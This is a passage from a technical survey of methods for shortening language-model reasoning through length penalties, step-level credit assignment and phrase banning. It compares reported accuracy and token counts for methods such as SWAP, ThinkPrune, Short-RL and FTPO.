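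The lamp solution is far too short to divide into 350-token steps, but we can use it to show the calculation by counting each line as a step. Suppose τ is 1 and the model gives the answer 21 a probability of 5% before it starts the solution. This probability and the others are invented.

| Line | Probability of 21 afterwards | Gain | Share of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Filler | 5% | 0 | 12% |
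| 2. 48 lamps | 10% | 0.69 | 6% |
| 3. 24 pairs (wrong) | 2% | −1.61 | 61% |
| 4. Correction for the broken lamps | 60% | 3.40 | 0.4% |
| 5. 21 pairs | 99% | 0.50 | 7% |
| 6. Repeated check | 99% | 0 | 12% |

Unlike a rule that counts words, this one penalizes lines 4 and 6 differently. The correction gets almost no penalty, and the useless check gets about thirty times as much. Most of the total penalty falls on the mistake that made the correction necessary.

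Each step also gets a *progress reward* if it raises the probability of the correct answer above its previous best. Line 4 gets 1.79 for raising the probability to 60% from a previous best of 10%. SWAP adds these rewards and penalties to the ordinary correctness advantage only for correct rollouts, so a wrong rollout gets nothing for partial progress.

On the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, SWAP raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 47.7% to 53.4% and cut average length by 64%. On the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 66.8% and length fell by 51%. The paper also trained several variants of the smaller model to find out which part of the method produced these gains.

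| Variant | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average, five tests | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.4% | 26.7% | 23.5% | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| Penalty on the whole rollout | 79.5% | 29.8% | 21.8% | 48.6% | 4,251 |
| Progress rewards, no penalty | 85.7% | 32.5% | 24.3% | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| Fixed penalty per step | 83.7% | 25.2% | 20.6% | 49.1% | 2,250 |
| Penalty divided evenly among steps | 86.4% | 32.9% | 25.4% | 53.4% | 4,676 |
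| SWAP | 86.5% | 33.9% | 23.3% | 53.4% | 3,486 |

Penalizing the length of the whole rollout cut length by over 56% but lowered the MATH-500 score by 3.9 points. The paper concludes that the penalty removed essential steps. The model's average over all five tests was still slightly above the original model's. The damage is clearer against the variant with progress rewards and no penalty, which averaged 3.9 points higher. But the whole-rollout variant also had no progress rewards, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap.

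A fixed penalty per step was much worse for hard problems. Compared with no penalty, it lowered scores by 7.3 points on AIME 2024 and 3.7 points on AIME 2025. It penalizes every step, even in solutions no longer than the group's median, so removing a step always reduces the penalty.

The variants in the last two rows apply the same total penalty to a long rollout, but one divides it evenly among the steps and SWAP divides it according to each step's contribution. SWAP's responses are 25% shorter, but both variants have the same average accuracy, so the even division didn't cause additional errors overall. The accuracy gains seem to come mainly from the progress rewards, which were enough to reach 52.5% without any length penalty.

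### Steps that matter only later

SWAP's estimate can undervalue a step that helps only when a later step uses it. Defining a variable or proving an intermediate result may not immediately make the model more likely to guess the answer. Suppose working out the 48 lamps in line 2 had left the probability of 21 at 5%. Line 2's gain would be zero, and it would receive the same share of the penalty as the filler in line 1, about 16%. Line 4 would get the credit for the answer, even though it needed the 48 to reach 42.

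The method has a partial safeguard. Each token's advantage includes the rewards and penalties of its own step and all later ones, so line 2 is credited with the gain from line 4. Line 1 is credited too, because the safeguard covers everything before a gain, whether or not it is useful. The penalty for line 6 also lowers the advantage of the lines before it. Only text after the last gain has no gain to offset its penalty.

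Large steps also help, since a 350-token step will often contain both a preparatory result and its use. With steps of 150 tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 86.5% to 83.6%. The paper attributes this to excessive penalties on small, low-gain pieces. Separating preparatory results from their use would also lower accuracy, but none of the variants tests that explanation. Steps of 650 tokens did badly because they were too coarse to separate padding from useful reasoning. On AIME 2024, responses became 56% longer and accuracy fell by 4.9 points.

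The same problem arises with a check that finds no error. Its gain is close to zero, although the habit of checking may be valuable because it occasionally catches a mistake. SWAP can credit the check only in the rollouts where it catches one.

### Counting segments instead of tokens

Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping*, also argue for penalising steps rather than tokens, but their method, GRSP, works quite differently. It uses a list of keywords to divide the reasoning into segments and sorts them into five groups by length. In each group, it compares the rollout's number of segments with the average for the same problem:

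penalty for a length group = (number of segments − average number) ÷ standard deviation

GRSP then adds up the five penalties with weights from 1.2 for the shortest segments down to 1.0 for the longest, multiplies the total by 0.005 and subtracts it from the rollout's reward. GRSP changes what the penalty counts, but the result is still one score for the whole rollout, so needed and useless segments receive the same training signal. And since keywords mark where segments begin, a model can lower its segment count by avoiding those words.

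Song and colleagues weight short segments more heavily because wrong responses from four open models contained more of them. But hard problems could cause both the short segments and the errors, as with earlier counts of reflection words.

Song and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard mathematics problems with Reinforce, a simpler relative of GRPO. Without a penalty, the model wrote an average of 27 segments per response. GRSP lowered this to 21, but two ordinary penalties on token length raised it to 52 and 142, and most of the extra segments were very short. They think these penalties interfered with learning from correct answers, so the model began rushing through many small steps. Whatever the cause, sustained work within a step disappeared while the number of steps increased.

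Compared with training without a penalty, GRSP reduced tokens by only 1% under Reinforce and 6% under GRPO, and accuracy fell by 0.1 and 0.3 points. The two token-length penalties lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 2.2 points and made responses longer in two of four cases. When long segments were given the greatest weight instead, accuracy collapsed under Reinforce but not under GRPO, so the order of the weights may matter less when the training method is more stable.

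### Aiming at the text after the answer

Padding is easiest to identify once the correct answer has appeared. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* reports a test with the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The paper split responses to MATH-500 at uncertain transition words, removed segments from the end and had the model answer from what was left. Removing the last segment saved 26.8% of tokens and lowered accuracy only from 92.8% to 92.6%. Removing the last four saved 67.4% but lowered accuracy by 8.6 points.

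The paper's training method, AES, uses the shortest correct rollout in each group as a reference. In a longer correct rollout, it lowers the advantage only of high-entropy tokens beyond that length. In the four-rollout example, the 6,000-token solution would keep its full advantage for the first 2,000 tokens and for every low-entropy (confident) token after that. AES shortened the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses by 53% and raised its average accuracy on four tests from 64.9% to 68.7%. The boundary is crude, though, because a solution that takes a different approach to the same problem may still need steps after token 2,000.

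Tan and colleagues trained a separate model to find the first sentence that reaches the correct answer. They then reduced the advantage of the text after it by up to half, depending on how many checks and changes of approach that text contained. The later text still got some credit, but less than the solution. They combined this method with a length penalty and tested each part on the 7-billion-parameter distilled model.

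| Training | Average accuracy, four tests | Average tokens | Redundant steps after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 71.3% | 7,263 | not given |
| Length penalty only | 68.9% | 4,944 | 4.8 |
| Reduced credit after the answer only | 70.3% | 5,174 | 3.4 |
| Both | 71.1% | 4,656 | 3.5 |

Here, targeting redundant steps did improve accuracy. Adding the reduced credit to the length penalty raised it by 2.2 points and also shortened the responses. The length penalty alone shortened them slightly more than the reduced credit alone, but it left more redundant steps after the answer, so it must have cut more from other parts of the response.

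Wei and colleagues go further and edit the rollouts. Their program finds a point where the model has reached the correct answer and can finish from there, cuts the reasoning after that point, and has the model write its final answer. They then train the model to prefer the edited version to the original. To avoid penalising the solution, this training reduces the probability of only the part of the original after the cut.

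The experiment compared these edits with GRPO alone and with GRPO plus a length penalty on three Qwen3 models. The length penalty changed the amount of reasoning by only −3% to +4%, and answers were repeated about as often as before. The edits reduced reasoning by 17% to 25%, and average accuracy was 0.7 to 1.1 points higher than with GRPO alone, though the largest model did better still with no further training. Because the length penalty barely shortened the reasoning, the experiment doesn't show what a stronger penalty would have removed.

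All these methods use the known answer to decide where padding begins, but the model won't have that answer when it later works alone. In the lamp solution, the program would check 24 against the known answer, keep the correction in line 4 and cut only line 6. From such examples, the model has to learn to continue after 24 and stop after 21 without being given the correct answer. If it instead learns to stop at the first answer, it will also omit the correction in line 4.

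## How much reasoning can be cut before accuracy falls?

In experiments on mathematics, small reasoning models have cut their token use by half or more while losing no more than about three points of average accuracy. The losses are usually larger on hard problems, and beyond a certain point, even slightly shorter reasoning is much less accurate. That point depends on the problem, the model, and when and how strongly training encourages shorter reasoning.

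### Length that comes from the training method

Some of the length may have little to do with reasoning. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that reinforcement learning can lengthen responses simply through the way it averages over tokens. They analysed proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older relative of GRPO in which a second model estimates the expected reward at every token. In PPO, the last token gets the full credit or blame for the final reward. With the usual setting, each earlier token gets 95% as much as the one after it. In a long response these shares add up to about 20 times the reward, however many tokens there are. PPO then averages over all the tokens, and training tries to make the resulting loss as low as possible. Leaving out the second model's estimates:

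loss ≈ −20 × reward ÷ number of tokens

| Response | Reward | Loss at 1,000 tokens | Loss at 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | −0.5 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Correct | +1 | −0.020 | −0.002 |

The loss falls with length for wrong responses and rises with length for correct ones. When a model often fails, training therefore favours long responses, even though the reward does not depend on length.

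Fatemi and colleagues tested this on four olympiad problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 never solved, so the reward was always −0.5. The loss fell as the responses grew longer. The loss formula produces this correlation whatever makes the responses grow, so the correlation can't show why they grew, although the cause can't have been success in solving the problems.

GRPO behaved differently on unsolvable problems, where the model's responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Every rollout in a group is wrong on these problems, so all the advantages are zero. Fatemi and colleagues think the responses shrank because their version of GRPO also penalises departures from the original model, and short responses incur less of that penalty. They argue that GRPO does favour longer responses after failure when a group has both right and wrong rollouts, because making a wrong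 response less likely also makes the model less likely to stop where that response stopped.

Some of the extra text may be useful even if the loss produced it. Fatemi and colleagues accept that a model can reach the right answer simply by continuing to generate text, and that training then reinforces the long response.

Fatemi and colleagues' remedy is a second round of training, using PPO and only eight problems from the MATH training set that the model sometimes solves. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses on MATH-500 fell from 4,842 tokens to 1,965, and its accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.0%. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 3,718 tokens to 2,041 and from 92.9% to 90.3%. They report that accuracy held or improved on average, but both models lost between 1.2 and 3.2 points on each of the three mathematics tests. The average rose only because of large gains on a multiple-choice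 science test. The reward penalised responses that did not put a final answer in a box, so part of those gains may come from learning to finish in the required form.

The shorter model also scored higher than the original on MATH-500 at a temperature of 0 (81% compared with 70%). Pipis and colleagues found that the original often loops at that temperature, so the training may have removed loops as well as padding.

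### Why correct answers are shorter

Fatemi and colleagues point out that correct responses are much shorter than wrong ones. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter distilled model averaged 3,204 tokens when it was right and 10,436 when it was wrong. Hard problems produce both long responses and mistakes, so this difference doesn't by itself show that shorter reasoning is more accurate.

Suppose a model answers 100 easy problems in 1,000 tokens each and gets 90 right, then answers 100 hard problems in 9,000 tokens each and gets 30 right. Its correct responses average 3,000 tokens and its wrong ones 8,000, although length had no effect on accuracy within either group. If the hard problems need 9,000 tokens, shortening those responses would lower accuracy.

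The relationship between length and accuracy also varies between models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted MATH-500 responses into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 was right 93.3% of the time in its best groups, which were fairly short, and 44.4% of the time in the longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored 84.4% in its longest group, a few points below its best. *ThinknCheck* (2026), which trains a small model to check claims against documents, found that medium-length reasoning was the most accurate. It notes that length was not the cause, since harder claims also led to longer reasoning.

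Comparing several attempts at the same question removes most of this difficulty. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared each response's length with the average length of correct responses to that question. Accuracy was high at almost any length on easy questions and low at any length on the hardest. On questions the model sometimes solved, accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length of a correct response and fell as responses got shorter or longer.

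This is better evidence that a response can be too short, though an early mistake may also make a response longer by leading to attempts to correct it. Researchers have to shorten the reasoning and test the model again to find out what shortening does.

### Tightening the limit step by step

*ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shortened reasoning by setting a token limit during reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned no reward if it came after the limit. In one variant, the researchers trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens, then 3,000, then 2,000. After each round, they looked at the versions of the model whose accuracy on older AIME problems had fallen by no more than a tenth, and kept the one that wrote the least. In the final tests, the models could write up to 32,768 tokens.

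| Model | Training limit | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average, four tests | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | None (original) | 82.9% | 29.4% | 56.8% | 10,355 |
| | 4,000 | 83.8% | 29.0% | 58.2% | 5,232 |
| | 2,000 at once | 82.9% | 27.0% | 56.9% | 4,650 |
| | 4,000, 3,000, 2,000 | 83.2% | 27.1% | 57.4% | 3,574 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | None (original) | 88.5% | 40.3% | 65.7% | 5,914 |
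| | 4,000 | 87.1% | 37.2% | 64.0% | 4,037 |
| | 2,000 at once | 86.1% | 33.3% | 61.7% | 3,429 |
| | 4,000, 3,000, 2,000 | 86.9% | 36.5% | 63.2% | 3,370 |
| QwQ-32B | None (original) | 95.1% | 78.8% | 85.6% | 8,763 |
| | 4,000 | 94.0% | 76.3% | 83.5% | 5,300 |
| | 2,000 at once | 93.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% | 4,824 |
| | 4,000, 3,000, 2,000 | 93.8% | 72.5% | 82.4% | 4,494 |

The distilled model used two-thirds fewer tokens with no drop in average accuracy. But it had only been trained to imitate R1 before this experiment, so training on correct answers could still improve it, and that improvement may have hidden some loss of accuracy from the shorter reasoning. DeepScaleR had already been through more reinforcement learning, so it had less room to improve, and it lost 2.5 points of accuracy even though its reasoning was cut by less. Huang and colleagues saw the same contrast with HAPO, which shortened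 the distilled model's responses by 49% with a 2% drop in accuracy and DeepScaleR's by 33% with a 5% drop.

Tightening the limit gradually helped both small models compared with going straight to 2,000 tokens, but it didn't help QwQ-32B. Hou and colleagues report that QwQ's average length on AIME 2024 could fall from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000 with little loss of accuracy, but that accuracy dropped sharply below that threshold. The table shows a similar pattern. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points as QwQ's AIME responses shortened from 13,822 tokens to 8,787, and by another 3.8 points as they shortened to 7,631. With 16 responses to each of 30 problems, a difference of 3.8 points could be partly chance.

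All three models kept writing far more than the limit on hard problems. After training with a 2,000-token limit, the distilled model still averaged 5,631 tokens on AIME 2024. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can still reason at length when it needs to. But the model may just not have learned to shorten its reasoning on these problems. Under GRPO, if every rollout for a problem overruns the limit, they all earn zero and the model learns nothing from them.

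The effect also appears outside mathematics. On GPQA, the distilled model's reasoning fell from 10,072 tokens to 4,639, and its accuracy rose slightly. In *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, Li, Duo and colleagues (2026) likewise report that a model trained to be brief on mathematics also wrote less on code and general-knowledge questions without losing accuracy.

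### What disappears first

Hou and colleagues counted phrases in the distilled model's MATH-500 responses before and after the three rounds. Hesitation words such as "wait" became much rarer per thousand tokens. Phrases that introduce a check, such as "double-check", became slightly rarer, and words tied to the calculation, such as "therefore", became slightly more common. The researchers conclude that the model keeps its core reasoning and sometimes skips a check.

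Rates per thousand tokens make the result look better than it is, because the responses shrank from 5,560 tokens to 1,938. The rate of "therefore" rose slightly, but it would have had to almost triple to keep the same number per response, so most of them disappeared. Many were probably part of repeated derivations, but we can't tell from the count.

GPT-4o also sorted the steps into nine kinds. Presenting the final answer, reassessing earlier work and trying other approaches took up a smaller share after training, while calculating and applying known results took up a larger one.

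In one example from Hou and colleagues, the shortened reasoning still includes a needed correction. Someone walks four miles every third day, and the question asks for the fewest miles she can walk in February. Starting on day 1 gives ten walks and 40 miles. When they stopped the original model after 2,000 tokens, it had used 453 on understanding the question and answered 40. The trained model used 166 tokens on understanding the question, reached 40, then checked whether she could walk less. Starting on day 2 gives nine walks and the correct answer of 36 miles.

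### A penalty that eases off on long solutions

A token limit is equally strict on every problem. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, tried to spare hard problems by using length as a sign of difficulty. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

reward = 1 + α ÷ √(number of tokens)

When the strength α is 4, shortening a correct response from 600 tokens to 300 adds 0.068 to its reward. Shortening one from 10,000 to 7,000 adds only 0.008, although it saves ten times as many tokens. This difference does not arise under the sigmoid rule, because that rule depends only on relative length.

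Ling and colleagues trained only on GSM8K. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which had made length overwhelm accuracy. The table shows accuracy, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Model | α | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Original | 76.5% (720) | 82.9% (5,446) | 27.7% (15,643) |
| | 2 | 86.2% (593) | 85.1% (3,606) | 33.3% (13,986) |
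| | 5 | 86.3% (411) | 81.9% (3,350) | 33.7% (13,327) |
| | 20 | 81.6% (246) | 77.5% (2,620) | 28.3% (12,192) |
| | 30 | 79.8% (205) | 74.6% (2,569) | 21.7% (12,391) |
| R1-Distill-7B | Original | 92.6% (1,629) | 92.4% (4,141) | 54.7% (12,816) |
| | 4 | 90.1% (218) | 91.3% (1,906) | 55.7% (9,058) |
| | 8 | 91.9% (139) | 88.5% (1,362) | 50.7% (9,618) |
| | 10 | 87.6% (133) | 78.9% (816) | 42.3% (7,242) |

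The headline results for the smaller model combine its best scores from α = 2 and α = 5. The model still beat the original on all three tests at α = 2, so combining them doesn't change the conclusion much. At α = 5, its MATH-500 score fell by a point.

At α = 4, the larger model, with 7 billion parameters, gave GSM8K responses that were 87% shorter, about twice the smaller model's largest reduction at a moderate strength. Ling and colleagues think GSM8K is so easy for the larger model that it can skip most of the working and still be right, and that it then skips working on harder tests too. Its accuracy also fell more suddenly than the smaller model's. From α = 8 to α = 10, its MATH-500 responses shrank by another 546 tokens and its accuracy fell by 9.6 points.

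After training, the model adjusted somewhat to problem difficulty. Only 26 of 1,319 GSM8K responses still had a separate thinking section before the answer, compared with 162 of 500 on MATH-500 and all 30 on AIME 2024.

Ling and colleagues attribute the collapse in accuracy to rewards that subtract the penalty from 1. A strong penalty can leave a long, correct answer with almost no reward, and accuracy falls sharply once responses are shorter than the model needs. Their own reward avoids the first problem by always giving a correct answer more than 1, but accuracy still collapsed at α = 10.

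The reward formula suggests why. At α = 10, a correct response earns 2.0 at 100 tokens and 1.5 at 400. If the model always succeeds with 400 tokens and succeeds 80% of the time with 100, the short version earns more on average (1.6), and it stays ahead until its success rate falls to 75%. At α = 2, it would need a success rate of 92% to stay ahead. A strong bonus for brevity on easy problems therefore trains a model to shorten its reasoning even when this causes some errors, and the habit can carry over to problems where it causes far more.

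Accuracy can also fall without responses getting shorter. When α rose from 20 to 30, the smaller model's AIME responses became slightly longer, yet its accuracy fell by 6.6 points, so the reasoning that remained must have become worse.

### Waiting until the model is right

Hou and colleagues and Ling and colleagues both started from models that could already reason. In *Shorten After You're Right*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that pushing for shorter responses is riskier while a model is still learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles involving two to eight people. When they used a standard length reward from the start, responses soon became very short and accuracy became unstable.

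If short attempts score better from the first training step, the model stops producing long ones, and its training rollouts no longer include strategies that take many steps to discover. The length reward also ranked wrong rollouts by length, so a long wrong attempt scored worse than a short wrong guess. Yuan and colleagues found that the model's reasoning became less varied under this reward.

Their own method, Short-RL, adds a length term to the reward only under three conditions:

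- The rollout's answer is correct.
- The share of correct rollouts in the current batch is no more than 5 points below the best so far.
- The rollout is more than 200 tokens longer than the shortest correct one for the same problem. Those within the 200 tokens all get the same bonus.

The second condition requires only that accuracy be stable, so a model that consistently solved a tenth of the puzzles would meet it. In practice, Yuan and colleagues found that the condition often kept the length term switched off early in training.

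| Method | Logic puzzles | Tokens in training | Tokens at the end | Mathematics | Tokens in training | Tokens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length reward | 79% | 1,477 | 2,632 | 47.2% | 2,523 | 3,072 |
| Length reward in a later stage | 82% | 1,477 | 763 | 46.8% | 2,523 | 1,678 |
| Short-RL | 93% | 889 | 535 | 48.0% | 1,692 | 1,700 |

*The mathematics columns are for the DeepScaleR training setup, averaged over five tests. Tokens in training are averages over the main training run.*

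Yuan and colleagues report that responses during training were on average 40% shorter for the puzzles and 33% shorter for mathematics, and this length determines much of the compute that training uses. The finished models' responses were 80% shorter for the puzzles and 45% shorter for mathematics. In two other mathematics setups, responses during training were 11% and 21% shorter on average, again with about the same accuracy or better.

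The 14-point gain on the puzzles is harder to explain. Adding the length reward in a later stage also produced short responses but gained only 3 points, so brevity alone can't explain it. Yuan and colleagues also found that Short-RL scored higher than a token limit they call ThinkPrune. However, they describe ThinkPrune as a cosine-shaped reward, which isn't the rule Hou and colleagues used, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original method.

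Relaxing the safeguards could lower accuracy. Without the 200-token allowance, responses were shortest and accuracy fell, while allowances of 100 to 300 tokens all worked. Applying the length term more often also shortened responses and could lower accuracy.

### Difficulty, size, timing and strength

If researchers knew how much reasoning each problem required, they could penalise only the excess. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) proposes measuring this by stopping the reasoning after each step, asking the model for its answer, and recording the first point at which the answer is correct. In the lamp problem, a model that can halve 42 in its head would answer correctly after line 4, and a weaker one would need line 5. The paper therefore treats difficulty as a property of a problem and a model together. The measurement applies to only one chain of thought, so another chain might reach the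 answer in fewer steps. A lucky guess can also make a problem look easier than it is.

*PACE* (2026) derives how strong a fixed length penalty can be before a model gets more reward for giving up on a hard problem than for solving it. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 minus a fixed weight per token, and giving up at once earns 0, a 10,000-token solution earns more than giving up only if the weight is below 0.0001. At that weight, adding 500 tokens of padding on an easy problem lowers the reward by only 0.05. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), like DDCA, weakens the penalty on correct rollouts when the model rarely solves the problem. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coarser rule, under which a penalty on reflection words does not apply to mathematics and reasoning in thinking mode.

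*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) argues that the best length of reasoning falls as models become larger and more capable, which should leave more to cut. But a newer, larger model may already reason briefly, leaving less to cut. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), a report on models trained to make decisions, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 61.7% on the report's test of calculation-heavy decisions without a length penalty and 52.9% when the penalty began at 512 tokens. Without the penalty, though, about a third of its responses failed to finish within 4,096 tokens. The developers chose to start the penalty at 3,072 tokens. The 27-billion-parameter version already reasoned briefly and finished reliably, and the same training made no clear difference to it.

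Some evidence suggests that the penalty need not be delayed. Meta says it trained Muse Spark, released in April 2026, to answer correctly while penalising it for thinking time. On tests such as the AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer and then shortened its reasoning. Meta doesn't describe switching the penalty on partway through training, so a mild enough penalty may let a model explore even if it applies from the start.

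Some damage appears only after long training. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) rewarded short correct answers and added a length penalty on wrong ones. Every run with the penalty eventually collapsed into very short, less accurate responses. Even when the penalty was a thirtieth as strong as the reward for brevity, the collapse came by step 800, so a shorter experiment could have ended before it appeared.

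A penalty that is too strong can lower accuracy much sooner. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and subtracted 0.005 from the reward for every token. Within 50 steps, its GSM8K responses fell from 78.4 tokens to 29.4 and its accuracy from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward still rose, because saving 49 tokens added 0.245 and the lost accuracy subtracted only 0.183.

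*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that models with 0.6 and 1.5 billion parameters trained stably until they had compressed their reasoning by a factor of about 1.6. Accuracy then fell to zero, and the models filled the token limit with repetition. The paper attributes this collapse to a minimum number of intermediate tokens that a problem requires. That minimum can't correspond to a fixed compression ratio, since Hou and colleagues compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning by a factor of 2.9 without a collapse. Their model started at over 10,000 tokens per response, much of it rechecking, whereas the Llama model's 78 tokens could have held little besides the calculation.

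## Can overused phrases and mixed languages be penalised without harming reasoning?

Developers can remove thousands of overused phrases from a model's fiction with little effect on its school arithmetic, if the method acts on whole phrases and stops lowering a phrase's probability once it is unlikely to appear. No comparable evidence exists for removing words that a model uses to make an argument. Penalties on mixing languages have a worse record. Holding a model to one language has often lowered its accuracy on hard problems.

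### Four ways to suppress a phrase

To find overused wording, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, had models write 2,000 pieces of fiction and compared how often each word and phrase appeared there with how often it appears in human text. Gemma-3-12b, an open Google model, used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do. The researchers put the most overused items into ban lists of up to 8,000 patterns and compared four ways of enforcing the lists.

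Token banning subtracts 100 from the logit of a phrase's first token in every context. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", a ban on "catatonic" also blocks every other word that starts with the token "cat". A long ban list blocks much of the ordinary vocabulary this way.

With backtracking, the program waits until the whole phrase has appeared, then returns to its first token, lowers that token's probability at that position, and samples again. The token stays available everywhere else, but the rewriting is slow. Output per second fell by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000, which Paech and colleagues consider a worst case.

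The other two methods train the model, so they don't slow it down afterwards. Both train on the positions where the program backtracked. In one example, the text so far is "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara", and the preferred tokens are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". DPO uses one preferred token per example, while the researchers' own method, final token preference optimisation (FTPO), uses several and limits how far the logits can move.

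### When a soft ban lets a word through

Backtracking doesn't have to ban a phrase completely. Its strength ranges from 0 to 1:

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10 × strength)

At a strength of 1, this divides the probability by ten billion. Any lower strength is a *soft ban*, under which the model can still use a word if it has no reasonable alternative. An alternative counts as reasonable if it passes a second rule, called min-p, which excludes every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's.

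Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and "tapestry" is on the list. After writing "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.0005. A strength of 0.2 divides the probability of "Tapestry" by 100, to 0.0099. "Mural" has only about 5% of that probability, and the min-p cut-off here is 10%, so "Tapestry" is still the only candidate. The model writes it, and the program ignores this occurrence from then on.

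With these settings, a banned word is certain to be chosen only if it was more than 1,000 times as likely as its nearest rival. "Wait" at the end of line 3 of the lamp solution was less than three times as likely as "So". The soft ban would cut its probability from 67% to 0.67%, while "So" stayed at 24%, and the min-p rule would then exclude "Wait". A soft ban still allows words that have no alternative, but a fork always has alternatives, so it works much like a full ban there.

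### What FTPO holds in place

FTPO compares each preferred token with the rejected one:

gap = logit of the preferred token − logit of the rejected token

Training increases the gap between the two logits until it reaches a margin, normally 2. If "Elara" starts with a logit of 5 and "Nadia" with 3, the gap is 3 − 5 = −2, so training raises the logit for "Nadia" and lowers the one for "Elara". Training stops pushing the pair apart once "Nadia" leads by 2, which makes it about seven times as likely as "Elara".

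The full training loss has two more parts:

loss = preference loss + λ₁ × drift of the competing tokens + λ₂ × drift of all other tokens

Drift is the average squared change in a logit from its original value. The logits of the competing tokens (rejected and preferred) can move a certain distance without penalty, but any change to the other tokens' logits is penalised. Paech and colleagues measure drift in logits rather than probabilities because probabilities must add up to 1. Lowering the probability of "Elara" automatically raises the others, so a penalty on changes in probability would also affect tokens unrelated to the phrase.

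They tested these safeguards by changing one at a time. GPT-5 marked the writing out of 100 for spelling, coherence, repetition and overall quality.

| Version of Gemma-3-12b | Banned phrases removed | Writing quality | Average widening of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.80 | 0 |
| FTPO, normal settings | 84.5% | 67.89 | 5.2 |
| No stopping margin | 98.2% | 19.57 | 8.5 |
| No limit on competing tokens | 94.5% | 39.65 | 5.4 |
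| Strong limit on competing tokens | 55.9% | 69.68 | 2.7 |

Without the stopping margin, the model collapsed into repeating single words. *Antislop* attributes a 71% fall in quality to removing the limit on competing tokens, but the paper's figures show that this fall came from removing the margin. Removing the limit lowered quality by 42%. The gap was hardly wider without the limit than under normal settings, yet the writing was far worse, so how far training pushes a phrase down can't fully explain the loss of quality.

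### Results on writing and arithmetic

| Method | Patterns on the list | GSM8K | Writing quality | Banned phrases removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma-3-12b | | 88.8% | 67.8 | |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 87.6% | 68.9 | 92% |
| | 4,000 | 88.0% | 67.3 | 90% |
| | 8,000 | 88.9% | 67.5 | 83% |
| DPO | 2,000 | 84.7% | 63.0 | 82% |
| | 4,000 | 86.1% | 58.2 | 81% |
| | 8,000 | 86.4% | 54.6 | 81% |

Token banning did the most damage to the writing. With 8,000 patterns banned, the quality score fell to 28 and the text had heavy repetition, misspellings and incoherent passages. Backtracking removed every banned phrase and raised the score slightly above the original. Paech and colleagues give GSM8K scores only for the two trained versions, so the effect of the other methods on arithmetic is unknown.

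If these scores come from all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 1.2 points. FTPO's largest loss is that size and could be chance, but DPO's loss of 4.1 points is too large for that. Both methods lost most on GSM8K with the shortest list, so the arithmetic loss seems more likely to be a side effect of the training than a result of how many phrases are missing. FTPO also had a side effect with 2,000 patterns, when its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 59.0% to 55.9%.

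DPO also loses less writing quality when it keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. On a list of 1,000 patterns, this setting kept the loss under 1%, but it removed only 75% of the banned phrases, compared with 94% for FTPO. FTPO still has the better trade-off between removing phrases and preserving quality.

Two larger models, Mistral-Small-3.2 and Llama-3.3-70B, lost 0.5 and 0.6 points on GSM8K after FTPO. The Llama model tended to repeat itself under this training, so the researchers adjusted only its output layer, and about a third of its banned phrases remained.

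### Why fiction is the easy case

The banned phrases came from stories. "Voice barely above a whisper" has no role in solving a maths problem, so a model can drop it without skipping a step. GSM8K is also so easy that a model could skip a few checks without lowering its score. The study shows that developers can remove needless phrases precisely, but not that they could remove connectives as precisely.

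FTPO's precision might even harm reasoning. The preferred tokens are the other tokens to which the model gave a high probability at that position. In a story, changing the princess's name from Elara to Nadia does no harm. But at the end of line 3 of the lamp solution, the likely alternatives to "Wait" are "So" and "The", and both skip the correction. Training on that example would teach the model to continue with the wrong figure. "Therefore" would be a safer word to penalise, since "so" or "thus" can often replace it.

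One of the bans in *Antislop* does affect sentences that express a logical relation. Some models overuse the form "It's not X, it's Y", so Paech and colleagues wrote search patterns to detect it and its variants. Backtracking on these patterns reduced the rate to zero in stories by Qwen3-4B. But the same form is a natural way to correct a mistake, and one of the published patterns would match "the answer isn't 24; it's 21". The program would return to "isn't" and choose another word in its place. The model might then write "the answer is 21", which is harmless, or "the answer is 24", which leaves the mistake uncorrected. The researchers did not test this ban on reasoning.

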